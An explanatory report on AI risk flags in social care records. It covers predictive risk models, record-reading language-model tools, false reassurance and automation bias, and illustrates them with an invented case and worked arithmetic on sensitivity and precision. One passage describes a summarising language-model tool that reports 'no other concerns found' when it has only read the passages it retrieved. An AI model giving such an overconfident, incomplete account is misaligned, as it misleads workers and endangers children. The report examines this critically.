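# AI Risk Flags in Social Care Records: False Reassurance, Automation Bias and Who Owns the Judgement

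## What AI risk flags are and how records produce them

Social care agencies keep long written records about the people they support or investigate, and some now run software over those records to pick out people who may be in danger. A *risk flag* is a mark, score band or alert that the software attaches to a person's record as a sign that harm may be likely or present. In child protection, a flag can influence whether a social worker investigates a family, how soon they visit and how closely a manager checks the work. In adult social care, a flag may concern a fall, a worsening illness or neglect by a carer.

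Agencies buy or build such software partly because they handle so many reports. New York City's child protection agency received 60,571 reports of abuse and neglect in the 2024 fiscal year, and its investigators substantiated only 22.6 per cent of them, according to the Center for New York City Affairs' *Watching the Numbers 2025* (2025). Erin Dalton, who directs human services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and pioneered scoring there, told the Associated Press in 2022 that workers should not have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information". Past failures are another reason. The University of Bristol's *The (problematic) rise of predictive analytics in children's social care* recounts that British councils turned to data systems after reviews of child deaths in which services had not identified the children at risk.

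A worker using the software may take a missing or low flag as a sign that a child is safe. Decisions may also gradually shift from the professional to the software without anyone choosing this.

### The path of a referral

A case usually begins when somebody outside the agency, such as a teacher, nurse, police officer or neighbour, reports possible maltreatment. In England this report is called a referral. A worker then decides whether the agency will investigate it (*screening in*) or not (*screening out*). A screened-out family may get an offer of voluntary support, known in England as early help, or nothing.

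If the worker screens the report in, a social worker investigates. She visits the home, sees the child, speaks to the parents and asks the school, the family doctor and the police what they know. If the investigation confirms the concern, the agencies agree a plan to keep the child safe and review it until they close the case or ask a court to remove the child. Adult safeguarding in England follows a similar path, from a concern to an enquiry to a plan.

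A flag can appear at any of these points. It probably matters most at screening, because the worker knows least then and a wrong "no" may end the agency's attention altogether.

### One referral and three screens

In an invented case, a nursery worker in an English town phones the council about Owen, aged four, who has a bruise on his upper arm that he will not talk about. His mother's new partner has started to collect him. The council already has a record of one earlier referral, two years ago, which a worker closed without an investigation. It also has a record that the mother is behind with her rent. Owen's file has a hospital letter about a burn, saved as a scanned attachment. Last winter a housing officer called about the boiler and wrote in the tenancy notes that a man was shouting at the child. A neighbouring council once had the partner's own daughter on a protection plan, but nobody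 has linked him to Owen's household.

Suppose the council uses a *predictive risk model*, a statistical model that turns past records into a score for the chance of a future event, such as a child's removal from home. Long before Owen's referral, an analyst picked the event to predict, collected several years of old referrals whose outcome the council knew, and used a program to give each recorded item a weight based on how strongly it was associated with that outcome. The items had to be things a program can count, such as earlier referrals, the mother's age or rent arrears. When the nursery phones, the software looks up the people in the referral, fills in the items and adds up their weights. In logistic regression, a common type of predictive risk model, the total *z* becomes a probability *p* through the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

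If every referral starts from −3.6, and Owen's gains 0.5 for the earlier referral and 0.4 for the arrears, then *z* is −2.7 and *p* is about 6 per cent. A manager has decided that the red band begins at 15 per cent, so the screening worker sees a green "low". If the software had joined the partner's old record to Owen's, and that record had added another 1.5, the score would have been 23 per cent and the band red. If the manager had set the threshold at 5 per cent, Owen's first score would have been red, and so would the scores of a great many other children. The bruise adds nothing to either of Owen's scores, because this model has no item for it.

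The model leaves out the burn, which is in a scanned letter, and the shouting, which is in free text. It also leaves out any harm that nobody reported. The event the analyst chose, removal from home, is a further problem because it is something the council does. A child whose abuse the council missed therefore counts in the old data as a child to whom nothing happened.

Missing links like the one to the partner are common in English records. In *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026), a survey by the Local Government Association, the councils' national body, and the Department for Education, 62 per cent of authorities named incompatible systems as a barrier to sharing data with outside partner organisations, and 60 per cent named the lack of unique identifiers. Only 49 per cent collect the NHS number, the health service's patient identifier, in all children's social care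 cases, and the share is 28 per cent in early help. Just 5 per cent have data-sharing agreements with all their partner organisations outside the area. Some councils have worked to link their data. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Critical analytics?* describes a platform run by Barking and Dagenham, in London, that combines children's and adults' social care data with housing data.

Suppose instead that the council has a *record-reading tool*, which is software that searches, summarises or marks up the text of case notes and is now usually built on a language model. It can read material that the risk model cannot. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025) explains that social workers record mostly in free text, and that important facts about a child can end up buried in the file. North Yorkshire has developed a search tool that indexes every piece of data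 in its system. A worker types a question in everyday language and gets a summary drawn from notes, reports and other documents. A time audit found that the time taken to search for a safety plan fell from an average of three minutes to ten seconds.

The tool might process Owen's file as follows. It copies the text into an index. The housing note is missing because the council never connected the tool to the housing system, and the hospital letter is included only if the software can turn the scanned image into text. When the worker types a question about earlier signs of harm, the software finds the passages closest in meaning and passes them to the language model. The model produces a paragraph that lists one earlier referral, which was closed, and a burn that the mother called accidental, followed by "no other concerns found". The tool might also mark the record with a label such as "possible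 physical harm" if the burn scores above a threshold set by the supplier or the council.

The phrase "No other concerns found" is worrying because a busy worker will easily take it for a fact about the child, when it is true only of the passages the software retrieved.

Information is also lost before the software runs. In 17 per cent of the authorities that answered the Local Government Association, social workers collect information and type it into the system later. In another 32 per cent, they have several ways to record it but must still transfer it afterwards. A tool that reads the file on Tuesday may therefore miss Monday's visit. The notes are also slanted. Georgetown Law's *Data and Automation in Child Welfare*, a reading list from critics of these tools, cites a 2023 study by Devansh Saxena and colleagues on the weaknesses of case notes as data: they vary from worker to worker,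 contain perceived risks in place of facts and leave out the workers' own mistakes.

A language model can also add things. Lacey (2026), in *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care*, gathered the concerns of councils and suppliers for the Social Care Institute for Excellence, a British charity. The councils and suppliers worried that some tools interpret as well as transcribe, which makes it hard to tell apart what the person said, what the software inferred and what the practitioner concluded.

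The simplest flag is a rule written by someone at the council, with no statistics or language model involved. The rule might be that three referrals within twelve months should raise an alert, and the case management system checks the dates whenever a worker logs a new referral. Research in Practice counts triggers and notifications of this sort among the automated workflows that may or may not involve AI. Owen has two referrals, two years apart, so the system shows nothing. More calls might not have changed that, because a neighbour's call that a worker logs as "information only" isn't counted. Anyone can read the rule and see what it leaves out, but when no alert appears, a worker can't tell from the screen that a rule ran.

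Depending on which system the council bought, Owen's worker sees a green band, a paragraph that mentions a burn, or a blank space, but nobody has yet looked at his arm.

### Terms for the errors

If the worker now relaxes about Owen and he is in danger, that is *false reassurance*, which means being less concerned about a person at risk because software gave no flag or a low score. It often results from *automation bias*, the habit of relying on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. Automation bias is not always the cause, though. A worker who reads and weighs the whole file and still closes the case may be badly wrong without it.

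The habit can produce two kinds of error. An *omission error* is a failure to notice or act on a problem because the software did not flag it. For example, the worker sees the green band, screens the referral out and never opens the hospital letter. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong flag when available information contradicts it. This happens if the software wrongly matches Owen's grandfather to an offender of the same name, and the worker opens an investigation although the two dates of birth on her screen differ.

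Two measures describe the tool's performance. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmed people whom the tool had flagged. If 50 of the children referred in a year come to harm and the tool had flagged 30 of them, its sensitivity is 60 per cent. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who come to harm. If the tool flagged 300 children in total, including those 30, its precision is 10 per cent. Both figures change with the threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the 50, but usually also flags many more children who would not have come to harm.

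An *override* is a worker's decision that departs from what the score or flag suggests, such as investigating Owen's bruise despite the green band. The *named professional* is the identified practitioner who makes a judgement about a case, records the reasons and answers for it. At this stage of Owen's case, that is the screening worker, whose name goes on the decision even if she read only the screen and not the file.

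### How common the tools are in England

Nobody has a reliable count of risk flags in English social care. The Department for Education acknowledged in its March call for evidence, *AI & technology in children's social care* (2026), that it had limited information on how councils use AI in practice.

The best recent figures come from a Local Government Association survey conducted in November and December 2025 and published in July 2026. Of the 151 eligible authorities, 110 replied. Seventy-nine per cent use AI in children's services, but only 4 per cent have an AI strategy specific to those services. Another 38 per cent have an AI strategy for the whole authority.

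These figures do not show how many authorities use AI to predict harm or flag people. The survey's definition of AI included systems that predict an outcome, but the follow-up question covered only which products authorities use, not what they use them for. Among the 87 authorities that use AI, 95 per cent named Microsoft Copilot, a general office assistant, and 53 per cent named Magic Notes, a note-writing tool for social workers. Eight per cent have an in-house product and 18 per cent named something else, and either group could include a risk model.

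The nearest thing to a count of authorities using prediction is a self-rating exercise in the same survey. Eleven authorities (10 per cent) rated themselves at a service design level whose description includes using predictive analytics to support decisions, and nine (8 per cent) at a technology level whose description includes predictive or AI analytics. But each description also covers several other things, and authorities between two levels were told to choose the higher. A third of authorities have staff who use statistical analysis such as regression in their daily work, which suggests that risk models built in-house are uncommon, though bought ones are harder to rule out.

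Older counts do not establish how common these flags are. The University of Bristol's article cites a study that found 53 UK councils using predictive systems to score and flag families, for anything from debt and homelessness to future mistreatment of children. The *FoI Responses working paper* (2021) found that predictive analytics was uncommon in sorting child protection referrals, but that many English councils had some form of family tracker and that councils may avoid or obscure the subject when asked under freedom of information law. In an earlier Local Government Association survey across all council services, reported in CYP Now's *AI in children's services*, 22 per cent of the councils using or exploring AI used predictive AI and 70 per cent used generative AI. Some of that predictive use is for budgeting, not for flagging individuals. The UK government's *Guidance for developing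 data analytics tools* gives the example of forecasting how many care placements a council will need.

Tools that handle text are more common. *AI in local government* (2026), a review of 101 case studies, found that note-taking, transcription and translation were the most common uses across councils. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, told the Department for Education that AI in children's social care is still at an exploratory stage and mostly supports "low-risk" tasks, in which it includes summarising case records. There is some reason to doubt that label, since a summary that leaves out the burn could put Owen at risk.

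The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (29 September 2026) describes many care providers as being at an early stage, with no AI yet in use. Councils seem to be further along. In the County Councils Network's 2025 survey, *County Spotlight*, 70 per cent of the county and unitary councils that had rolled out AI used it in adult social care, compared with 54 per cent in children's services. The flags in the government's guide come mostly from sensors rather than case notes. Some devices track heart rate, breathing and temperature and alert carers if a person deteriorates, while others detect changes in gait that may suggest frailty. AI also drafts care plans, which care staff must review for accuracy.

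Official figures may miss some AI use in adult social care. Lacey's contributors agreed that staff already use AI both through formal tools and informally, in what is called "shadow" use. His evidence is deliberately thin, drawn from six conversations with suppliers and sector bodies and one session with 54 participants. He presents it as intelligence for the sector, not as formal research.

### New York City's scores

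Predictive risk models have a longer public history in the United States. Vice, citing an American Civil Liberties Union report that is now several years old, reported that agencies in about 11 states used risk models in child welfare. New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) uses scores to choose which cases its staff should look at again.

ACS developed two models in-house after the deaths of two children, with help from academics at two local universities, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*. Since 2017 one model has helped the agency assess families in preventive services, which aim to keep children safe without removing them from home. The other, launched in 2018, identifies the cases at highest risk of severe harm. Its purpose, in the city's words quoted by Vice, is "to prioritize child abuse and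 neglect cases for quality assurance reviews".

Much of what the public knows about that model comes from The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025). According to a summary of the findings in Defector, an online magazine hostile to the agency, the model uses 279 variables and is based on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. The variables include the neighbourhood, the mother's age and any past involvement with ACS, even where the agency found no abuse or neglect. The Social Science Research Council gives a different account of the data, with more than 260 data points and training cases from 2009 to 2017 for the two models. ACS's own technical audit of the original model found substantial variation across racial and ethnic groups, which the agency attributes partly to real differences and partly to bias.

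Because the model counts past involvement, each time ACS looks into a family it adds to the record that can later raise that family's score. The model has very little to count for a family that ACS has never met, and this bears more directly on false reassurance.

ACS defends its algorithms by saying that they only prioritise cases for employees to review and make no final decisions. According to the Social Science Research Council, ACS also uses the scores to determine how closely it monitors families during investigations, and to class them as "high risk" or "low risk" when it assesses whether they are ready to leave preventive services. A mistaken "low risk" rating at that point could help to end the agency's contact with a child who still needs it. New York City's official list of algorithmic tools for 2025, *LL35* (2026), includes six for ACS.

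Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defender office, wrote in a post with the same title as The Markup's article that ACS flags families without telling parents, lawyers or even caseworkers. If that is right, the caseworker on the investigation cannot rely on a low score, because she never sees one. She could still be falsely reassured if no reviewer calls about the case and she takes that to mean her work is sound.

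## Why the absence of a flag says little: the arithmetic

How far a missing flag should lower a worker's concern depends on how common serious harm is among the children referred, what share of the harmed children the tool flags, and how many children it flags altogether. An illustrative council receives 1,000 referrals, and 100 of the children referred come to serious harm. Its tool flags 20 per cent of the children who are harmed (its sensitivity), and 40 per cent of its flags are correct (its precision). These rates are similar to those of a set of English models that, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*, missed four in five children at risk and were wrong in six flags out of ten.

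### One thousand referrals

With a sensitivity of 20 per cent, the tool flags 20 of the 100 harmed children. Those 20 make up 40 per cent of its flags, so it flags 50 children, 30 of them wrongly. That leaves 950 children without a flag, and 80 of them come to harm. Before the worker looks at the screen, a child's chance of harm is 100 in 1,000, or 10 per cent. Once she sees no flag, it is 80 in 950, or 8.4 per cent. If she would have visited a family at 10 per cent, it is hard to see why she should not visit at 8.4 per cent.

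A flag from the same tool raises the chance of harm from 10 to 40 per cent, so it is informative. A worker who has learned this may wrongly assume that the absence of a flag is equally informative.

The tool's accuracy is no guide either. It correctly flags 20 harmed children and correctly does not flag 870 unharmed children, so it is right about 890 of the 1,000, or 89 per cent. A program that flagged nobody would be right about all 900 unharmed children, or 90 per cent.

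Now suppose the sensitivity is 70 per cent and the precision is still 40 per cent.

| | Sensitivity 20% | Sensitivity 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Children flagged | 50 | 175 |
| Flagged children who come to harm | 20 | 70 |
| Children not flagged | 950 | 825 |
| Unflagged children who come to harm | 80 | 30 |
| Chance of harm without a flag | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 86.5% |

Here a missing flag is informative, because it lowers the estimated chance of harm by almost two thirds. This tool is better at finding harmed children, but accuracy is lower than before because it also produces 105 wrong flags.

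The chance that an unflagged child will be harmed is the overall rate of harm multiplied by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), where *s* is the tool's sensitivity and *f* is the share of all children it flags. If the tool flagged children at random, *s* would equal *f*, and a missing flag would not change the estimated chance of harm. A missing flag is reassuring only if the tool flags a much larger share of harmed children than of all children.

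Lowering the threshold can add a great many flags. In *Identifying Early Help Referrals for Local Authorities with Machine Learning*, Lima Neto, Bailiss and colleagues (2023) built models to predict which young people assessed for early help by Leicestershire County Council were given its most intensive support. They used 14,360 records, and about 33 per cent of the young people had been given that support. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, a logistic regression had a sensitivity of 16 per cent and a precision of 50 per cent. A cut-off of 0.25 raised the sensitivity to 82 per cent and reduced the precision to 38 per cent. By the formula above, a missing flag at the higher cut-off would lower the chance that a young person needed the support only from 33 to 31 per cent. At the lower cut-off, it would lower the chance to 21 per cent, but the model would flag about 72 per cent of everyone assessed.

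*Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a model that used American health insurance claims to predict child abuse and neglect. Its sensitivity was 98.5 per cent, but its specificity, the share of unharmed children whom a tool leaves unflagged, was only 9.5 per cent. If it performed the same way on the illustrative council's referrals, a missing flag would be reassuring, because the chance of harm would be below 2 per cent, but only about 87 of the 1,000 children would lack a flag. The model's published accuracy was 74.8 per cent, which is consistent with the other two figures only if about 73 per cent of the children in the test data were positive cases. On the council's referrals, where the rate is 10 per cent, its accuracy would be 18 per cent.

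How much a missing flag reassures also depends on the overall rate of harm. In *Predictive analytics in child protection*, Munro (2019) gives the example of a tool with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent. Where 10 families in 100 are abusive, the tool flags 27, nine of them correctly. Where 40 in 100 are abusive, it flags 48, 36 of them correctly. Munro is concerned with the flagged families, but the rates for unflagged families can be worked out from the same figures. In the first group, one of the 73 unflagged families is abusive, or 1.4 per cent. In the second, it is four of 52, or 7.7 per cent. An agency that moves a tool from new referrals to families already under investigation therefore can't treat a missing flag as equally reassuring.

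### When reassurance cancels the benefit

A tool that flags only a fifth of the harmed children can still do good if workers don't relax much about the children it doesn't flag. We can calculate how much they can relax before the tool does more harm than good.

Let *s* be the sensitivity, as before, and let *q* be the chance that the agency would investigate a harmed child if it had no tool. Once the agency has the tool, that chance becomes *q*₁ for a harmed child with a flag and *q*₀ for a harmed child without one. The agency used to investigate a share *q* of all harmed children. It now investigates *sq*₁ + (1 − *s*)*q*₀. The second figure is larger than the first only if

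*s*(*q*₁ − *q*) > (1 − *s*)(*q* − *q*₀).

On the left is the gain among flagged children, and on the right is the loss among unflagged ones.

Suppose the illustrative council would investigate 60 per cent of harmed children without the tool, and a flag raises this to 90 per cent. Of the 20 harmed children with a flag, it now investigates 18 instead of 12, a gain of six. Of the 80 without a flag, it used to investigate 48. If it now investigates only 42 of them, or 52.5 per cent, it loses that gain. The council therefore investigates fewer harmed children with the tool than without it if *q*₀ is below 0.525. At 0.50, it investigates 58 of the 100 instead of 60.

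A little complacency can cancel the benefit of the flags. With a sensitivity of 20 per cent, four harmed children go unflagged for each one flagged, so a fall of one percentage point in detection among the unflagged cancels a rise of four points among the flagged. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) mentions the same worry, that a model's misses could discourage social workers from pursuing valid concerns.

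At a sensitivity of 70 per cent, the council investigates 63 of the 70 flagged children who come to harm. That is more than the previous total of 60, so the total would rise even if workers ignored every child without a flag. This would still be a bad way to run a service, because the council would investigate none of the 30 harmed children without a flag, when previously it would have investigated 18 of them.

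The condition uses a single *q* for flagged and unflagged children, which probably overstates the tool's benefit. The tool may well flag children for the same reasons that workers would investigate them, such as a long history of referrals. Suppose the council would have investigated 17 of the 20 flagged children anyway. The flags then lead to one extra child being investigated, instead of six. The other 43 children the council used to investigate were among the 80 without a flag, and if workers now miss one of those 43, the benefit is gone.

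Workload can also lower *q*₀ without any change in workers' attitudes. The tool wrongly flags 30 children, and investigating them takes time that social workers could have spent on unflagged children. The council also cannot estimate *q*₀ from its ordinary records, because it may never hear about harm it did not investigate. It would have to audit a sample of unflagged cases.

### Thin records

The calculations so far assume that the tool works equally well for every family. It is unlikely to work as well for families with *thin records*, meaning that the agency holds little information about them, which leaves a model like New York City's with little to count.

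Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 referrals concern such families, and that 30 of those children come to harm. If the tool flags two children in this group, one of whom comes to harm, then 29 of the remaining 298 also come to harm, or 9.7 per cent. For these families, a missing flag lowers the estimated chance of harm only from 10 per cent to 9.7 per cent. The council's overall figure of 8.4 per cent would not show this.

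Child protection records are incomplete for reasons that have little to do with whether a child is safe. Munro describes the data as incomplete "in a non-random way", citing an estimate that only 10 per cent of maltreatment cases in England are reported and evidence that low-income families and ethnic minorities are over-represented. *The ethical implications and challenges of using AI in public services*, from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care and protection, gives the example of rural and urban families who have received different amounts of support in the past. A system might treat a history of little support as evidence of little need, and so give a low risk rating to families that services had failed to reach.

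Families whom agencies know well have the opposite problem. In New York City, for example, past contact can raise a family's score. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) adds that some American parents could not refuse services they might consider unnecessary, and that agencies then collected more data about them.

How developers fill gaps in the data also matters. Lima Neto and colleagues removed records missing more than 30 per cent of their values and replaced the other missing values with 0. In a count of school exclusions, a 0 that fills a gap looks the same as a 0 for a child who has never been excluded. A model can distinguish them only if its developers add a marker for the gap. The Leicestershire team added similar markers for items that did not apply to a child, such as employment status for under-16s.

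### Proxy outcomes

The model in Owen's case predicted removal from home. This is a *proxy outcome*, a recorded event that stands in for the harm itself. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* notes that the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the best-known American model, predicts removal and placement in foster care. The English models behind the worked example also predicted steps that services took, such as making a child protection plan.

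*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates deciding how a recorded event represents the outcome people care about from predicting that event, two tasks that developers tend to conflate. Developers can test the prediction on records held back from training. They can't test the choice of event this way, because the records don't contain the outcome it represents. Strong results on the held-back records therefore don't prove that a model predicts harm.

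Suppose the illustrative council removes 50 of its 100 harmed children from home, and no other children. Suppose also that the 20 harmed children the tool flags are all among those 50. A test against removals would give a sensitivity of 40 per cent (20 of 50), but the sensitivity for harm is 20 per cent (20 of 100). The test would leave out the 50 harmed children who stayed at home.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues. The test is to consider what would still be worrying about a model that predicted its proxy perfectly. A perfect predictor of removal would give a low score to a child whose abuse nobody will discover, and to a child whose mother will throw the abuser out before a court has to act. A practical check is to train a model on one outcome and test it against several others, such as hospital admission, a new referral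 or placement in care. If children with low scores have few hospital admissions as well as few removals, there is more reason to trust the score. But hospital data have gaps too, since a child with a bruise like Owen's may never see a doctor.

### Selective labels

Outcomes may also be recorded for only some children, because an earlier decision determined whether anyone would look. Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*, a label being the outcome recorded for a case. Doctors have known a version of it since at least the 1980s. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes this version as verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test and researchers judge a cheaper test on those patients alone.

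In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) studied 83,311 referrals to Allegheny County's child maltreatment hotline between 2010 and 2014. They could see whether a child was placed away from home within 730 days only if a worker had screened the call in. A model trained on the screened-in calls estimates the chance of placement for children whom a worker thought worth investigating, which differs from the chance for all children referred. Statisticians often correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving extra weight to its rarer cases, but that requires some examples of every kind of case. If workers always screen out a certain kind of call, the data contain no outcomes for it, and the model's score for such a call is extrapolated from other kinds of call.

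The error can go in either direction. When De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated workers who were right to screen out certain cases, a model trained only on the investigated cases did not perform well on the others. The researchers could detect this only by also testing the model on the screened-out cases. In the real Allegheny data they found less cause for concern, because the model gave fairly low scores to the calls that workers would confidently have screened out. The model and the workers agreed on these calls, but both may have been wrong about the same cases. The proposed remedy has a similar limit, because it treats a case as safe if workers would almost always have screened it out, and so depends on the workers being right. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) reports later simulations in which selective labels reduced the performance of every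 method that learned from outcomes.

If developers count screened-out children as unharmed, the tool's results will look more reassuring than they should. In the worked example, the council investigates 60 of the 100 harmed children without using the tool and records no harm for the other 40. If developers test the tool on these records, and the 20 harmed children it flags are all among the 60, its measured sensitivity is 20 in 60, or 33 per cent, when the true figure is 20 per cent. Harm is recorded for 40 of the 950 unflagged children, or 4.2 per cent, half the true rate of 8.4 per cent.

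*A validated Screening instrument for Child Abuse and Neglect (SCAN)* records 102 cases of maltreatment, identified by consensus diagnosis, among 24,963 children in an emergency department screening study. The count rises to 209 when it includes reports to a child protection agency about children who had screened negative. A report is weaker evidence than a diagnosis, and some of these children may not have been maltreated. But if the larger count is right, the screening caught at most 49 per cent of the cases, because all the additional children had screened negative.

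Selective labels remain a problem after an agency starts using a model. As Munro points out, if a child with a low rating stays at home, the only test of the rating is whether someone makes another referral. Children who never reach the agency are even harder to account for. Lima Neto and colleagues acknowledge that the Leicestershire data left out 23,420 young people who were not referred for assessment "but possibly should have been".

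Successful help can distort a score in a similar way. If a worker visited a family in serious danger and kept the child safe, the data record the family's characteristics alongside an outcome of no harm. Guerdan and colleagues cite work showing that models that ignore this effect underestimate the risk for the people an intervention would help most. A low score might then lead an agency to withhold the kind of visit that had kept similar children safe.

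### The comparison with unaided workers

Defenders of these tools can reasonably reply that workers without software also miss children. In the worked example, the council fails to investigate 40 of its 100 harmed children before it has any tool. A tool that misses 80 per cent of harmed children may still be worth having if it flags some whom the workers would have missed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies going back to 1954 for the view that statistical models generally predict better than people do. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (2020) reports that risk models are more accurate than unaided judgement at predicting events such as maltreatment, but lack utility.

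In *Can Social Workers Estimate the Likelihood of Future Actions and Events?*, Wilkins and Meindl (2023) showed 12 real, anonymised referrals to 581 English social workers and asked them how likely various later events were, such as a child coming into care. They compared 21,193 forecasts with the case files. Events that the workers rated as more likely did happen more often, but the workers overestimated the chance of almost every event. They were most accurate when they called an event very unlikely. In a companion analysis, *Measuring the ratio of true-positive to false-positive judgements* (2024), the same researchers found that workers beat chance on 11 of the 12 referrals but also raised many false alarms. In *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare*, Wilkins and Benett (2025) gave the same referrals to ChatGPT, which did better than the average social worker on 11 of the 12, although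 the difference was not statistically significant.

We can't tell from these results how many harmed children an unaided worker misses, because there were only 12 referrals, the workers were volunteers, and many of the events were actions by the council. The older studies that Wilkins and Meindl review have the same problem with missing outcomes as the software. Forrester found in 2008 that only 11 of 400 quickly closed referrals came back because of actual or suspected maltreatment, and concluded that workers were identifying serious risk fairly accurately. But a child whom nobody reported again would have counted as a success. Farmer and Lutman followed children for longer and found worse results. They tracked 138 cases in which a child had gone home from care, and 59 per cent of the children suffered maltreatment within five years.

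Workers will be using the software, so an agency needs to know whether they do better with it than without it. Even a fair comparison of the software against the workers would not fully show this. A tool that forecasts better than workers do could still lead them to investigate fewer harmed children.

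## Tests of predictive models against past records

Most of the published evidence on predictive risk models comes from old cases. Developers take several years of records, fit a model to some of them and use it to score the rest. They already know what happened to the children it scored, so they can count how many who had the outcome it was meant to predict got a high score. No worker sees the scores, so the test puts no family at risk.

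Developers have to wait for outcomes. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) calculated how many children in referrals made between March 2010 and April 2014 were referred again, or went into a placement, within two years. A model that needs two years of follow-up learns from cases at least two years old. By then the agency may have changed its forms, its managers and its view of which families to investigate.

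If developers divide the records at random into a set for fitting the model and a set for testing it, they test it on cases from the same months as the fitting cases, and sometimes on a second report about the same child. Fitting the model on older cases and testing it on newer ones is closer to how an agency would use it.

Developers usually summarise the results with one of two measures. The *area under the curve*, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen child with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen child without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. To calculate *average precision*, an analyst ranks the children from highest score to lowest, works down the list, calculates the precision each time she reaches a child with the outcome, and averages those figures. Guessing gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of children who have the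 outcome.

Average precision and AUC can give very different impressions of the same model. Suppose two children in 100 come to harm, and a model ranks them 10th and 20th for risk. The precision is 1 in 10 at the first child and 2 in 20 at the second, so the average precision is 0.10. But both children rank above most of the other 98, so the AUC is 0.86. An agency that visited the top 20 families would find both children and make 18 visits to families where no child was harmed. Whether that is a good use of its time depends on how many visits it can make, which neither measure takes into account.

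A test on past records can therefore show how well a model separates one group of children from another, and how many harmed children it misses at a given threshold. It can't show what workers will do with the scores, so it gives the sensitivity and the share of children flagged for the arithmetic above, but not the fall in investigations among children without a flag.

### Four English authorities

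What Works for Children's Social Care, a research body for the sector, published the best-known English test in September 2020. It worked for 18 months with four anonymous councils, one each in the North West, the South West, the West Midlands and the South East. Practitioners in each council chose two outcomes to predict, and the councils supplied three to seven years of data.

All eight predictions are about whether a case will escalate after a point where a social worker has to decide whether to act. One that is very close to the problem of false reassurance is whether a child whose case a worker closed with "no further action" will come back within 12 months and then go on to a child protection plan or into care. Another is whether a family that successfully finished early help will need statutory services within a year.

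According to Community Care, the researchers built four versions of the model for each outcome. This let them compare models with and without text from social workers' reports, and see how models performed when trained only on earlier cases, as they would have to be in real use. Four versions of eight models would make 32, but CYP Now reports 24, so it is unclear how many the researchers finally tested.

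The researchers decided in advance to count a model as a success if its average precision was above 0.65, which was lower than they would want from a model in practice. None of the 24 models reached it. Ten had an AUC above 0.65, but the researchers gave this little weight because the models had mostly succeeded in recognising the many cases that were not at risk. On average, the models missed about four in five of the children who had the outcome, and about six in ten of their flags were wrong. The worked example above uses these error rates.

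The bar was stricter than it may look, because seven of the eight outcomes occurred in only 2 to 7 per cent of cases and the eighth in 17 per cent. For an outcome that occurs in 4 per cent of cases, a model with an average precision of 0.40 would be about ten times better than guessing and would still fail. If four in ten flags were right when so few cases had the outcome, the flags were informative, although CYP Now advises practitioners to consider whether a model's predictions "are really any better than guessing". The misses are harder to excuse, because a council that used these models to decide which closed cases to reopen would have left most of the relevant children's cases closed.

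The researchers warned that so many misses could discourage valid concern. That is a reasonable inference from the results, but the study did not test it, because no social worker saw the scores while making a decision. The researchers also asked 129 social workers what they thought of predictive analytics. Thirty-four per cent said that councils should not use it at all. Only 26 per cent supported the most popular use, identifying families for early help.

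Adding text from reports improved some models and made others worse. This surprised Michael Sanders, the organisation's executive director, because his earlier research in a single borough had found a large benefit. He suggested that written records are particularly likely to change over time as systems, ways of working and staff change, so a model trained on one team's phrases may work poorly on the next team's. The researchers turned text into data using methods from 2020, which are much weaker than current language models, so the result is poor evidence of what a newer model could extract from the same reports. Sanders's explanation could still apply to newer models, because recording habits can change whichever model is used.

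Adding more cases looked likely to improve just over half of the models, but adding older data did not.

### Replies to the study

Xantura, a company that sells predictive systems to English councils, objected that the researchers had used too narrow a range of data. Wajid Shafiq, its chief executive, pointed out that the models drew only on children's social care systems and had no data on school attendance, exclusions, youth offending or the wider family. One of Xantura's algorithms predicts which child protection cases will lead to a child entering care in the next six to 12 months. He said it was accurate more than 80 per cent of the time and identified 77 per cent of the cases.

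If the second figure is right, that algorithm misses far fewer children than the What Works models did, although Shafiq acknowledged that they predicted different outcomes. Children who already have a protection plan also have much fuller records than a child like Owen, whose nursery has just phoned about him. And "accurate more than 80 per cent of the time" could mean that more than 80 per cent of the flags were right, which would be impressive, or that more than 80 per cent of all the predictions were right. A model could achieve the latter by flagging nobody if fewer than one child in five went into care. Shafiq gave no number of children, no period and no description of the test. Sanders had already said that anyone who claims predictive analytics works should publish how effective their models are, and two percentages without those details are not enough to show that.

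Shafiq also argued that performance is only part of the matter. Xantura had worked with Hackney, in London, on a system for early help. He said that the models there performed much like Xantura's current ones, but that wider problems prevented the council from using them effectively. Hackney said, according to Community Care, that the system did not "realise the expected benefits". Shafiq says the work stopped in 2017, while Community Care says it stopped in late 2019.

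He added that front-line staff who use Xantura's systems see written case summaries and trends, drawn from several sources, to support their own decisions. This may discourage them from deferring to a number. The risk of false reassurance remains, because a worker may also take a short summary with nothing alarming in it as a sign that a child is safe.

The Association of Directors of Children's Services (ADCS), whose members would buy such systems, was more cautious. In ADCS's *Comment*, its president, Jenny Coles, said that the study had not tried to answer whether machine learning could ever work in children's social care. She thought machine learning worth exploring further if it could help councils support families before they reached a crisis. She is right that the study is limited. Results for eight outcomes in four councils can't rule out a better model elsewhere, but they make it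 unreasonable for a council to assume that it has one.

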